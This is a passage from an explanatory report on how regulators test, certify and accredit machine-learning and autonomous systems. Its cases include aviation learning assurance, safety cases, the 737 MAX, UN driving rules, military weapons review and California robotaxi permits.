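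The company chose this function because little could go wrong. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, and a poor one would normally just waste some fuel. Collins and the FAA classed the function as level D. Ford told the panel that the function offered nothing new to pilots and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself". Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year.

They used an issue paper, the FAA's procedure for settling questions that existing rules don't clearly answer. Collins first submitted a white paper with three kinds of information:

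- The design of the network, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate.
- The data, including how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings.
- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness rules. The approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, covers the network version of the function under several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance standards for aircraft equipment. An issue paper records what an applicant must show, and the equipment itself needs separate approval.

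The FAA required the network to meet the same level of assurance as the level D system that contains it. Collins could otherwise have argued that the network needed less scrutiny because the rest of the system would limit the damage from a bad network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA was being cautious, and that learned components must meet the same safety benchmarks as conventional ones until the agency has more experience. The requirement also prevents double counting, since the pilot's ability to reject bad advice is already a reason for the system's low level.

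All the published details come from Collins staff, including Cofer. They present the case as proof that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network, which seems fair for this function. But at level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor low-level requirements traced to code, so Collins and the FAA didn't have to solve the problems that make networks hard to approve at higher levels.

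The adviser network was also unusually easy to test, because its inputs are a few physical quantities and the conventional algorithm could in principle supply the right answer for any combination of them. There is no such algorithm for checking a network that takes photographs of runways as its input.

### Guidance first or cases first

EASA began with general guidance, publishing a roadmap in 2020, a first set of objectives in December 2021 and a 283-page version in March 2024. EASA said the 2024 paper was meant to give applicants an early view of what it might expect and was not definitive guidance. In the meantime, it applies the objectives to individual projects through special conditions.

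The guidance sorts applications by how much people remain involved. Level 1 applications assist a human, Level 2 applications work in a team with one, and Level 3 applications are advanced automation. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept only components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at assurance level A or B.

The FAA started later and preferred to learn from real projects. It hired a chief scientist for artificial intelligence in June 2022 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*) and published its roadmap in 2024. The roadmap keeps existing procedures except where they are clearly inadequate. It starts with frozen models in low-criticality functions, and treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience.

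An applicant in Europe can see most of the likely demands before designing anything. But an authority may write objectives before anyone knows how to meet them, as the bound on new inputs suggests. The American route produces only demands that at least one applicant has met, but it is slow, and an issue paper written for one company's altitude adviser gives another company no guidance on a runway detector. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more detailed positions on common uses.

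Manufacturers mostly want authorities on both sides of the Atlantic to require the same evidence, because they sell the same aircraft in both markets. If the requirements differ, a company has to certify the same network twice, which could make a modest function like the altitude adviser uneconomic. The Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* calls for globally harmonised rules that base the assessment of machine learning on its role in the overall system.

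### The dispute over ARP6983/ED-324

The engineering society SAE and EUROCAE are drafting a common standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A joint committee of companies, universities and authorities has worked on the subject since 2019. The draft follows the W-shaped development process and leaves DO-178C in place for the code that runs the network. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but only for frozen models trained on labelled data, and only up to level C.

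The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers produce a network and not enough on the network they end up with. It has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and supply evidence. The questions in this table are illustrations for a cruise-altitude adviser:

| Characteristic | Question for the altitude adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its outputs match the answers in the data used to build it? |
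| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside its operating domain, and what outside? |
| Expected error | How far off will it be on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence for its outputs? |
| Sensitivity | Does the recommendation jump when the aircraft's weight changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover all valid weights, winds and temperatures? |

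The FAA has a good argument for testing finished networks. Training usually starts from random weights, so a developer can follow exactly the same process twice and get two different networks. One may handle low sun well and the other badly, and tests can reveal this difference even though records of the process can't.

However, test results are only as reliable as the test data. If the test images came from the same airports as the training images, a table of results won't show it, so an approver also needs records of the process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes the committee's approach as performance-based, with system requirements guiding performance, data quality and process. The two sides may be closer than the objection suggests, and a standard that required both test results and process records would probably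 resolve most of it.

EASA is more worried about timing. It wants the standard ready in time to support its own rules, and would object if the committee dropped air traffic management or narrowed the technical scope.

### The position in late 2026

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence in aviation. The notice responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the notice leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

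The notice sets out a general framework. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply that framework to each area of aviation, as Unmanned Airspace also reported. When EASA (2026) summarised its recent work for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, it listed the first notice but not the second.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules. It also explores Level 3 operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The document is still a proposal, and even a final version would only be guidance.

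The joint standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a new target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

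Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned components by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary names no approved system, so it is unclear whether EASA granted any. The Collins issue paper remains the best-documented agreement with an authority, covering one advisory function at level D. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still recommends developing new standards and certification processes specific to artificial intelligence.

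In practice, learned components still cannot be approved at assurance levels A and B. EASA's stated starting position excludes those levels, and the committee has not agreed on any guidance for them. Issue 03's move into advanced automation doesn't in itself change this, because EASA's Levels 1 to 3 are separate from assurance levels. For example, an unattended system that counts birds near a runway could be Level 3 and still need little assurance.

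The amount of test data required helps explain the caution. For large airliners, regulators commonly expect failures of the severity that calls for level C to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from tests alone would take 300,000 hours of representative, failure-free data, which a developer could plausibly get from recorded flights. Level B would require 30 million hours, and level A would require 3 billion.

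For conventional software at those levels, approvers rely on traced requirements, reviewed code and test coverage, backed by decades of service experience. Learning assurance has no comparable record yet. A developer who wants to use a learned component in a critical function would probably have to design the system so that the component's failure could cause no more than level C harm. One way is to put a verified monitor around the component, but the developer would then have to persuade the authority that the monitor contains the component's failures.

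## Certification: who decides that a design is safe enough

A developer who puts a verified monitor around a learned component still has to convince a certifier that the whole machine is safe enough to use. Test results and proofs aren't enough by themselves, because each supports only a narrow claim. Developers usually use a safety case to connect these claims to a conclusion about the whole machine.

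### A safety case for the cliff robot

Suppose the developer claims that the robot will not drive over a stairwell edge while carrying parts across the depot at up to half a metre per second. This main claim depends on three smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports every open edge in time | Sensor tests at both stairwells; timing analysis | Anything that returns an echo can bear the robot's weight | Somebody may cover a stairwell with a dust sheet |
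| The robot then stops before any edge within 60 degrees of head-on | Stopping-distance geometry; 180 test runs without a fall | The floor is dry and the brakes are as strong as in the tests | Brakes wear |
| The robot never meets an edge at a steeper angle | Inspection of the rails along the stairwells | The rails stay in place | Builders may remove one |

The argument is that the sensor and brakes deal with approaches to an edge that are within 60 degrees of head-on, and the rails rule out all other approaches. A reviewer can challenge a specific part of this argument, for example by finding a stairwell with a gap in its rail.

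The 180 runs provide limited evidence on their own. If the developer made 60 runs head-on and 60 at each extreme angle, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about one in twenty at each angle. The geometry provides most of the support, and the runs mainly show that the real robot matches it.

The developer then has to answer the doubts. At 60 degrees the robot has about eight centimetres to spare, so its braking can weaken from 1 to about 0.61 metres per second squared before a wheel reaches the edge. A weekly brake test with a minimum of 0.7 would catch gradual wear. The storekeepers can check the rails each morning. The dust sheet problem requires either a different kind of sensor or a rule that nobody covers a stairwell while the robot is running, and the rule works only if the depot's staff follow it.

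The navy's safety board now has to turn this into a finding. If it is 95 per cent confident in each of the three claims, its confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 per cent. No formula determines whether that is enough. The board has to consider who might be at the bottom of the stairs, and whether putting a gate across the stairwell would be cheaper than arguing further.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

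UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products that operate without human supervision. The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. It lists topics for the safety case to address, along with common mistakes, but sets no maximum accident rate and prescribes no particular tests. The developer must always cover some topics and may omit others only with a recorded reason. For the cliff robot, such a list might prompt someone to ask what happens when people modify the building, a question the original designers may not have considered.

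The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The robot's weekly brake test is one. For cars, an indicator might be how often the vehicle gets too close to the one ahead. European Commission researchers tested two such measures on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. The measures might do better or worse on automated cars, which don't make the same mistakes as people.

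AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, deals with learned components. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Suppose the developer replaces the robot's sound sensor with a camera and a network that recognises edges. AMLAS would take the developer through six stages:

1. Define what the network contributes to safety. Here, it has to report edges early enough for the robot to stop.
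2. Turn that into requirements for the network, such as a minimum detection distance and a maximum rate of missed edges.
3. Show that the data suit those requirements, for instance by including worn steps and poor light.
4. Train the network and justify the choice of model.
5. Verify the trained network with data that its developers didn't use for training.
6. Put the network into the robot and check that it still meets its requirements there.

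Much of this resembles aviation's learning assurance. AMLAS adds a template for the argument at each stage, and the developer uses these to produce a part of the safety case that links the network to the hazard of falling down the stairs. The method can't determine how many missed edges are acceptable, since that depends on the rest of the robot.

### Arguing for the conclusion one wants

The people who write a safety case usually want to sell the machine. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that engineers find more hazards when they set out to show that a system is unsafe.

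In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open.

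Independent review, the obvious remedy, can also fail. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer needs enough time and expertise to disagree, and must not suffer for disagreeing.

Another remedy is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the method. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed building confidence in a claim by listing reasons it might be false and eliminating them. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's "Assurance 2.0" similarly requires developers to record "defeaters", meaning doubts that would undermine the argument if true. For the cliff robot, a reviewer could spend a day trying to make the sensor report a floor that isn't there. She would probably soon try sheets and cardboard, which a team collecting evidence that the sensor works would have little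 reason to test.

There is little controlled evidence that either remedy produces safer machines. Still, a list of doubts gives a certifier something useful to inspect. If the developer has already answered every doubt on it, they probably haven't looked very hard for others.

### Who checks, when and with what power

Governments use three main arrangements for deciding whether a design may go on sale:

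| Arrangement | Who checks | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A public authority, often with help from a technical service it has designated | Before sale | Refuse, restrict or withdraw approval |
| Self-certification with recalls | The manufacturer, with a regulator investigating problems | Manufacturer before sale, regulator mostly afterwards | Order a recall and impose penalties |
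| Third-party assessment | An assessing body that the state has designated and the manufacturer pays | Before sale | Withhold the certificate needed for sale |

Aircraft need approval before they enter service. The manufacturer and the aviation authority first agree which rules apply to the design. The manufacturer then shows that the design complies, and the authority issues a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

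European countries approve car designs in a similar way. For fully automated vehicles, the European Union's 2022 regulation requires tests, and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its life. It requires both because these systems are complex, according to EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database. Even driver assistance needs approval. Mercedes-Benz announced in November 2026 that it was the first carmaker to get German approval for assisted driving from point to point, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* (2026).

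In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some of them to test, investigates defects and can order recalls. This works well for requirements such as braking distance, which the manufacturer and the regulator can measure in the same way. But the federal standards don't cover how well a car drives itself, so a driverless car can meet all of them without anyone in the federal government having assessed its driving.

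The regulator can still act when something goes wrong. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The following month Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to correct how they behave after a collision. An authority approving the design in advance would have had to anticipate that situation to catch the fault, and it's far from certain that it would have done so.

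In the European Union, most machine manufacturers declare for themselves that their products comply with the law, but some machinery requires third-party assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, a manufacturer must use a third-party assessor, known as a notified body, if a safety function relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. This could include a robot whose learned component detects people and stops the arm. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies largely on existing product checks where artificial intelligence is a safety component of a regulated product, though its duties for such products don't apply yet. For many other high-risk uses, it lets the developer do the assessment.

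Prior approval and third-party assessment can stop a dangerous design before anyone gets hurt, but they also delay good designs. Self-certification is quicker and lets real use reveal problems that nobody predicted. It seems reasonable where a fault soon becomes visible and does limited harm, but less so for a fleet of driverless cars, where the first visible sign of a fault may be a death.

### The UN rules for automated driving

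The UN rules adopted in June 2026 exist in two versions with the same technical content, because countries belong to two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that under the 1958 agreement, vehicles made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition. Countries can fit its rules into their own systems, and China has said its national version will be more detailed.

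The 1958 version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The earliest likely date is the end of January 2027, later than the "roughly one month" that UN News reported in June. That many objections seems unlikely, since the countries that voted under this agreement were unanimous.

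Approval under the new rules depends on a safety case. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) reports that manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and data from real roads. They also need a safety management system, with documented procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

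This relies heavily on the authority's judgement. Under proposed guidance, the authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks among other things whether the company's safety policy shows commitment to safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the text. Two competent officials could easily disagree about that. Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer approved by a lenient authority can also sell in countries with strict ones. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also apply to countries that receive approved vehicles, Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, so the receiving countries have to trust that authority.

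The text also has gaps. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper listing requirements that have no matching assessment, and assessments that match no requirement. If nobody has specified how to check a requirement, authorities will probably check it in different ways or not at all. Japan has also pointed out that when a driving system uses one AI model for everything from perception to decisions, it is hard to find out why the system made a mistake. It wants the group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

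Another British paper discusses approving the driving system separately from the car. A software supplier could then go through one assessment and sell to several carmakers. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and after a crash it could be unclear which company was legally responsible. A workshop on applying the UN rules first met on 15 October 2026, so authorities are still working out such questions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

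### Britain, the United States and ships

Britain will add its own controls to the UN rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that passes the technical approval also needs authorisation to drive itself, and a company has to take responsibility for how it drives. Most of this system is not yet in place. Gardner wrote in July 2026 that the government still had to produce the secondary legislation and guidance for authorisation, operator licences and monitoring. The government aims to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

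American federal rules are changing in smaller steps. On 23 October 2026 NHTSA proposed removing some requirements for manual lighting controls in self-driving cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The proposal would also allow, but not require, cyan lamps to show that a car has an automated driving system. A company whose design conflicts with an existing standard can ask for an exemption, and NHTSA scheduled a workshop on that process for early December.

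NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The topics include safety cases, remote assistance and construction zones, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. Voting for the UN rules under the 1998 agreement commits the United States to considering them, but doesn't make them American law. So as of late 2026, federal law still doesn't require a company to submit a safety case before it sells a driverless car.

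Ships are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), that is the earliest possible date, and IMO recognised that it might have to revisit the timetable.

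The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment, and requires a risk assessment for approval. A human master remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene, but may be ashore. The state whose flag the ship flies certifies both the ship and the remote control centre. A centre that controls ships under three flags therefore answers to three governments, which may require different evidence. The planned trial period could show whether this causes problems in practice, although the mandatory code could be introduced before the trial ends.

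### Better than whom?

A certifier who accepts all the evidence still needs to know what level of risk is acceptable. People have proposed three main answers for driverless cars.

**Better than an average driver.** Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing automated cars when they are only 10 per cent safer than the average human driver would save more lives in most of their scenarios than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The same year, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said that such cars should be approved only if they cause less harm than human drivers. Applying this standard requires crash statistics and a fair human benchmark.

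The average human crash rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired people drive 10 per cent of all miles and have 10 crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 2. The average is 2.8. A car with 2.5 crashes per million miles is below that average, but a sober driver who switches to it becomes 25 per cent more likely to crash. A lower total of deaths can also hide a transfer of risk, for instance from passengers to pedestrians. Koopman has argued for this reason that beating the average isn't enough.

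The UN rules and Britain's Act both use the standard that an automated vehicle should drive as well as a careful driver. This standard requires evidence about particular situations as well as totals, because driving well on the motorway doesn't make up for running over a cyclist. An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane-keeping, includes a model driver for certain emergencies. After noticing a risk, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess it and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 times gravity over 0.6 seconds. From 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 metres to stop. By this measure, a car travelling at that speed fails if it hits a stationary obstacle it could have noticed 50 metres away, but may not fail if the obstacle appeared 20 metres away.

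Nobody has written such a model for most of driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, proposed guidance for the new UN rules lets manufacturers compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine the two. None of these approaches is presumed to be better, but manufacturers have to explain their choice. This flexibility is sensible while the methods are new, but it allows a company to pick the comparison its car is most likely to pass. An authority could prevent that by agreeing the method before it sees the results.

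Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye suggested in 2017 that society would accept no more than one death per billion hours of automated driving, about a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. The same number appears in the airliner target. An absolute limit like this doesn't depend on how badly people drive, and engineers can divide it among components.

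It is also the hardest to demonstrate. At 25 miles per hour, the rule of three requires 75 billion miles without a death. Waymo's fleet would need about 375 years to drive that far at its mid-2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter. Mobileye's researchers accepted that testing couldn't provide this evidence and proposed formal rules for the car's decisions and independent sensing systems. Their proposal again raises the question of whether the sensors fail independently.

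The careful-driver standard seems the best of the three for approving a design, because it is demanding and an authority can at least partly check it before the car goes into service. The average-driver comparison is more useful afterwards, once there are enough miles of driving to calculate it. An absolute rate suits parts such as brakes, whose failures engineers understand well. Machines without a human counterpart need a different benchmark. The depot's robot navigates by a sound sensor on a pole, which no storekeeper does, so the depot would probably compare the robot's risk with that of a person pushing a trolley.

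### The Boeing 737 MAX

Fisher and colleagues define certification as a finding by an independent body. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification can involve little independence even when a public authority signs the certificate. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. A software function called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had designed the function to rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

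The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is practical because the FAA can't employ enough specialists to check every part of every airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. American authorities had delegated work for decades while flying became steadily safer.

The inquiries found that important information did not reach the people who needed it. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA's technical staff had not been fully aware of how the function worked. The panel thought the staff would probably have demanded closer examination if they had been.

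The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its findings in September 2020. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in such roles said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so returning all the work to the agency would not by itself have guaranteed independence.

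Boeing changed the software so that it compares the readings from both sensors and activates only once for each event. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The following month Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a role in choosing who may act on its behalf. The law also restricts delegation for new or unusual features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react. The agency took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and returned part of it to Boeing in September 2025.

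A safety case would have recorded the ten-second test as a reason to doubt the assumption about pilots. Requiring developers to give the approver all such doubts might have mattered more than who employed the person checking them. But someone has to enforce that requirement, and an employee whose career depends on the product's success has a conflict of interest.

### Accreditation of assessing bodies

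If a manufacturer hires a private body to assess its product, someone needs to check that body too. In Europe each country has one national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany, which checks these assessors against international standards. Separate standards apply to testing laboratories and product certification bodies.

The accreditation body reviews the assessor's procedures, staff qualifications and financial interests, and watches its staff carry out assessments. If the results are satisfactory, it grants accreditation for a stated scope and returns regularly to check that the assessor still meets the standard. A government can then designate the assessor as a notified body for a particular law. Accreditation bodies from different countries also examine each other, so that one country has grounds to accept another's certificates.

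The scope of a body's accreditation matters as much as the accreditation. A body competent to test emergency-stop buttons may not know how to judge whether a set of training images covers the conditions in a factory. Few people have experience assessing learned components, and many of those people work for the companies that develop them.

Shipping has a comparable system. Flag states leave much of the inspection to classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules for ships and check that owners follow them. The IMO audits whether the societies' construction rules for oil tankers and bulk carriers meet its goals. DNV, one of the societies, reports that the rules of all twelve members of the main international association, including its own, still conformed in the latest round. The audit does not check how carefully a surveyor inspects a particular ship.

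Accreditation doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises when manufacturers choose and pay their assessors. An assessor that refuses too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Regulators could assign assessors themselves, or have a second assessor repeat a sample of assessments. Either would cost more, but repeating a sample would also show how often competent assessors disagree, which would be useful to know because safety cases depend so much on judgement.

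### General-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a program that uses a large AI model to carry out tasks such as writing software, ordering goods or operating other machines. These agents have no equivalent of an aircraft's type certificate, partly because certification depends on a stated use. The cliff robot carries parts across one floor, but a customer may ask an agent to do almost anything a computer can do, in conditions its developer never described.

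An Illinois law provides for audits of AI developers, and a 2026 California measure provides for a registry of auditors. OpenAI called for safety cases in September 2026. All three use parts of the older arrangements, but an audit, a registry of auditors and a safety case serve different purposes.

An audit of a company can establish whether it follows its own safety procedures. Such an audit is useful and resembles the UN's checks of carmakers' safety management systems, but it doesn't establish that a particular agent is safe for a particular job. Customers can use a registry to see who may call themselves an auditor, but its value depends on the conditions for joining. Bodies that assess agents can't demonstrate competence until there are agreed assessment methods.

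A safety case could come closest to certification if it made a narrow claim. If the depot uses an agent to order spare parts, the developer might claim that the agent can't spend more than £500 a day or order from unapproved suppliers, because a separate payment system blocks anything else. An assessor could test that system much as they would test the cliff robot's monitor. A claim that the agent will never do anything harmful, for any customer, would be very difficult to support with evidence, but the developer would still have a strong incentive to argue for it. The developer therefore shouldn't choose the claim alone.

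## Accreditation: the decision to put a system to a particular use

After a certifier finds a design safe enough, an accrediting official still has to decide who may use it and for what job. The official may have to consider matters that a safety certifier can leave aside, such as whether an opponent could intercept the machine's data.

Certification and accreditation decisions can differ. In January 2020 the US Department of the Interior formally grounded its fleet of about 800 drones because it feared that foreign-made parts, many of them Chinese, could leak data. Nobody had found that the drones flew badly. The department made exceptions for emergencies such as wildfires, so staff could still fly a drone over a fire but could no longer use it for jobs such as mapping land or monitoring wildlife.

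In October 2001, the Pentagon's operational test office reported that the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, was neither effective nor suitable for operations. Among other faults, it located targets poorly and performed badly in rain. American forces were flying it over Afghanistan anyway, sometimes armed with missiles that the test had not covered. Few other aircraft could watch one spot for most of a day, and the Predator had no crew on board to lose.

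### The steps in the US military

Suppose the US Navy wants a small drone that patrols an area, looks for enemy air-defence radars and attacks any it finds without asking an operator. The drone has to get through several overlapping steps: developmental testing, operational testing, approval to connect to military networks, and two reviews by senior officials.

In developmental testing, engineers check whether the drone meets its specification. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems warns that specifications are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. It also notes that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Without a pilot's years of training to draw on, the drone has only the capabilities its makers gave it.

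In task-based certification, one of the guidebook's methods, testers approve the drone one task at a time, much as a squadron qualifies a new pilot. They might clear it to patrol over open sea and to locate radars, but not yet to attack a radar near a town. The method requires realistic scenarios, which are slow to build, and grading tasks that involve complex decisions is partly subjective.

Operational testers then give the complete system to typical sailors. They judge its effectiveness (whether the unit can do its mission with the drone) and its suitability (whether the unit can keep it working from day to day). The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds requirements for autonomous systems and those that use AI:

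- Testers keep a separate set of test data that the developer never sees. It has to include new conditions, so if the developer trained the drone on radars in summer, testers might use radars under snow.
- They assess how well users can predict what the system will do, including after it has left its expected limits, and whether users can react to strange behaviour in time.
- They count how often the system does things it was not supposed to do, as well as how often it succeeds.
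- They look for emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected patterns that arise when parts interact. For example, two drones might each leave a radar to the other, so that neither attacks it.

The requirement about prediction could easily change a decision. Suppose the drone hits 90 per cent of its targets both over open water and along a crowded coast, but sailors predict its next move nine times in ten over water and only half the time along the coast. An accrediting official might refuse to allow the drone along the coast despite the equal hit rates, because a crew that can't predict the drone may not recognise a fault until after the attack.

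The manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. If the manufacturer trained the drone's tactics by trial and error in simulation, the testers have to plan without the manual. This gap is awkward because developers of new autonomous systems increasingly use both techniques.

A security official decides whether the drone and its control station may operate, and whether they may connect to a particular network. The official usually asks about encryption, known software flaws and who can send commands.

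These procedures grew out of office computing, but a security breach is more dangerous in an autonomous system. An intruder who alters the drone's list of radar signals can change what it attacks without taking control of it. The manual therefore requires tests against attacks on the AI, such as tampering with its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs. A drone that passes may still not be allowed to connect to a given network, since that depends partly on what else is on the network.

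### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The radar-hunting drone fits that definition. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, from the same officials except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The department created a working group to support these reviews when it revised the directive in January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

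The reviewers consider whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. They also consider whether the weapon keeps to the area and period its commander intended, and whether it stops or requests instructions if it can't. The directive requires realistic tests, including an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. It doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as an official explained to Breaking Defense (2023), though people often take it for a ban on weapons that act without a human.

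Some weapons don't need the senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need, but the legal review is still required.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current definition, such software may avoid senior review if a person approves each target, even if that person has only ten seconds and no other information. The proposal would close that loophole but would also send many more systems to the same few officials.

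### California's permits

California also divides the approval of driverless cars into stages, and two state agencies share the work:

| Permit | Agency | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Test on public roads with a person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test without anyone at the wheel |
| Deployment | DMV | Operate commercially within a stated domain |
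| Passenger service | Public Utilities Commission | Carry the public, first without charge and later for fares |

The DMV looks mainly at how the car drives, while the commission asks how the company will protect its passengers and serve people with disabilities. A company that wants to sell driverless rides needs approval from both.

In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had reported more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. But the DMV was responsible for safe driving, the commission was concerned mainly with passengers, and the city issued no permit that it could withhold. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October, the DMV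 suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep the permit for testing with a driver.

The owner of a place can also keep out a car that both agencies accept. Waymo had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco for two years before the city's airport gave it a permit in September 2025. The permit has its own three stages: tests with a person at the wheel, then driverless rides for staff, then service to the public. An airport has reason to worry about crowded kerbs and blocked traffic even if the car drives well elsewhere.

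### Two authorities, one edge

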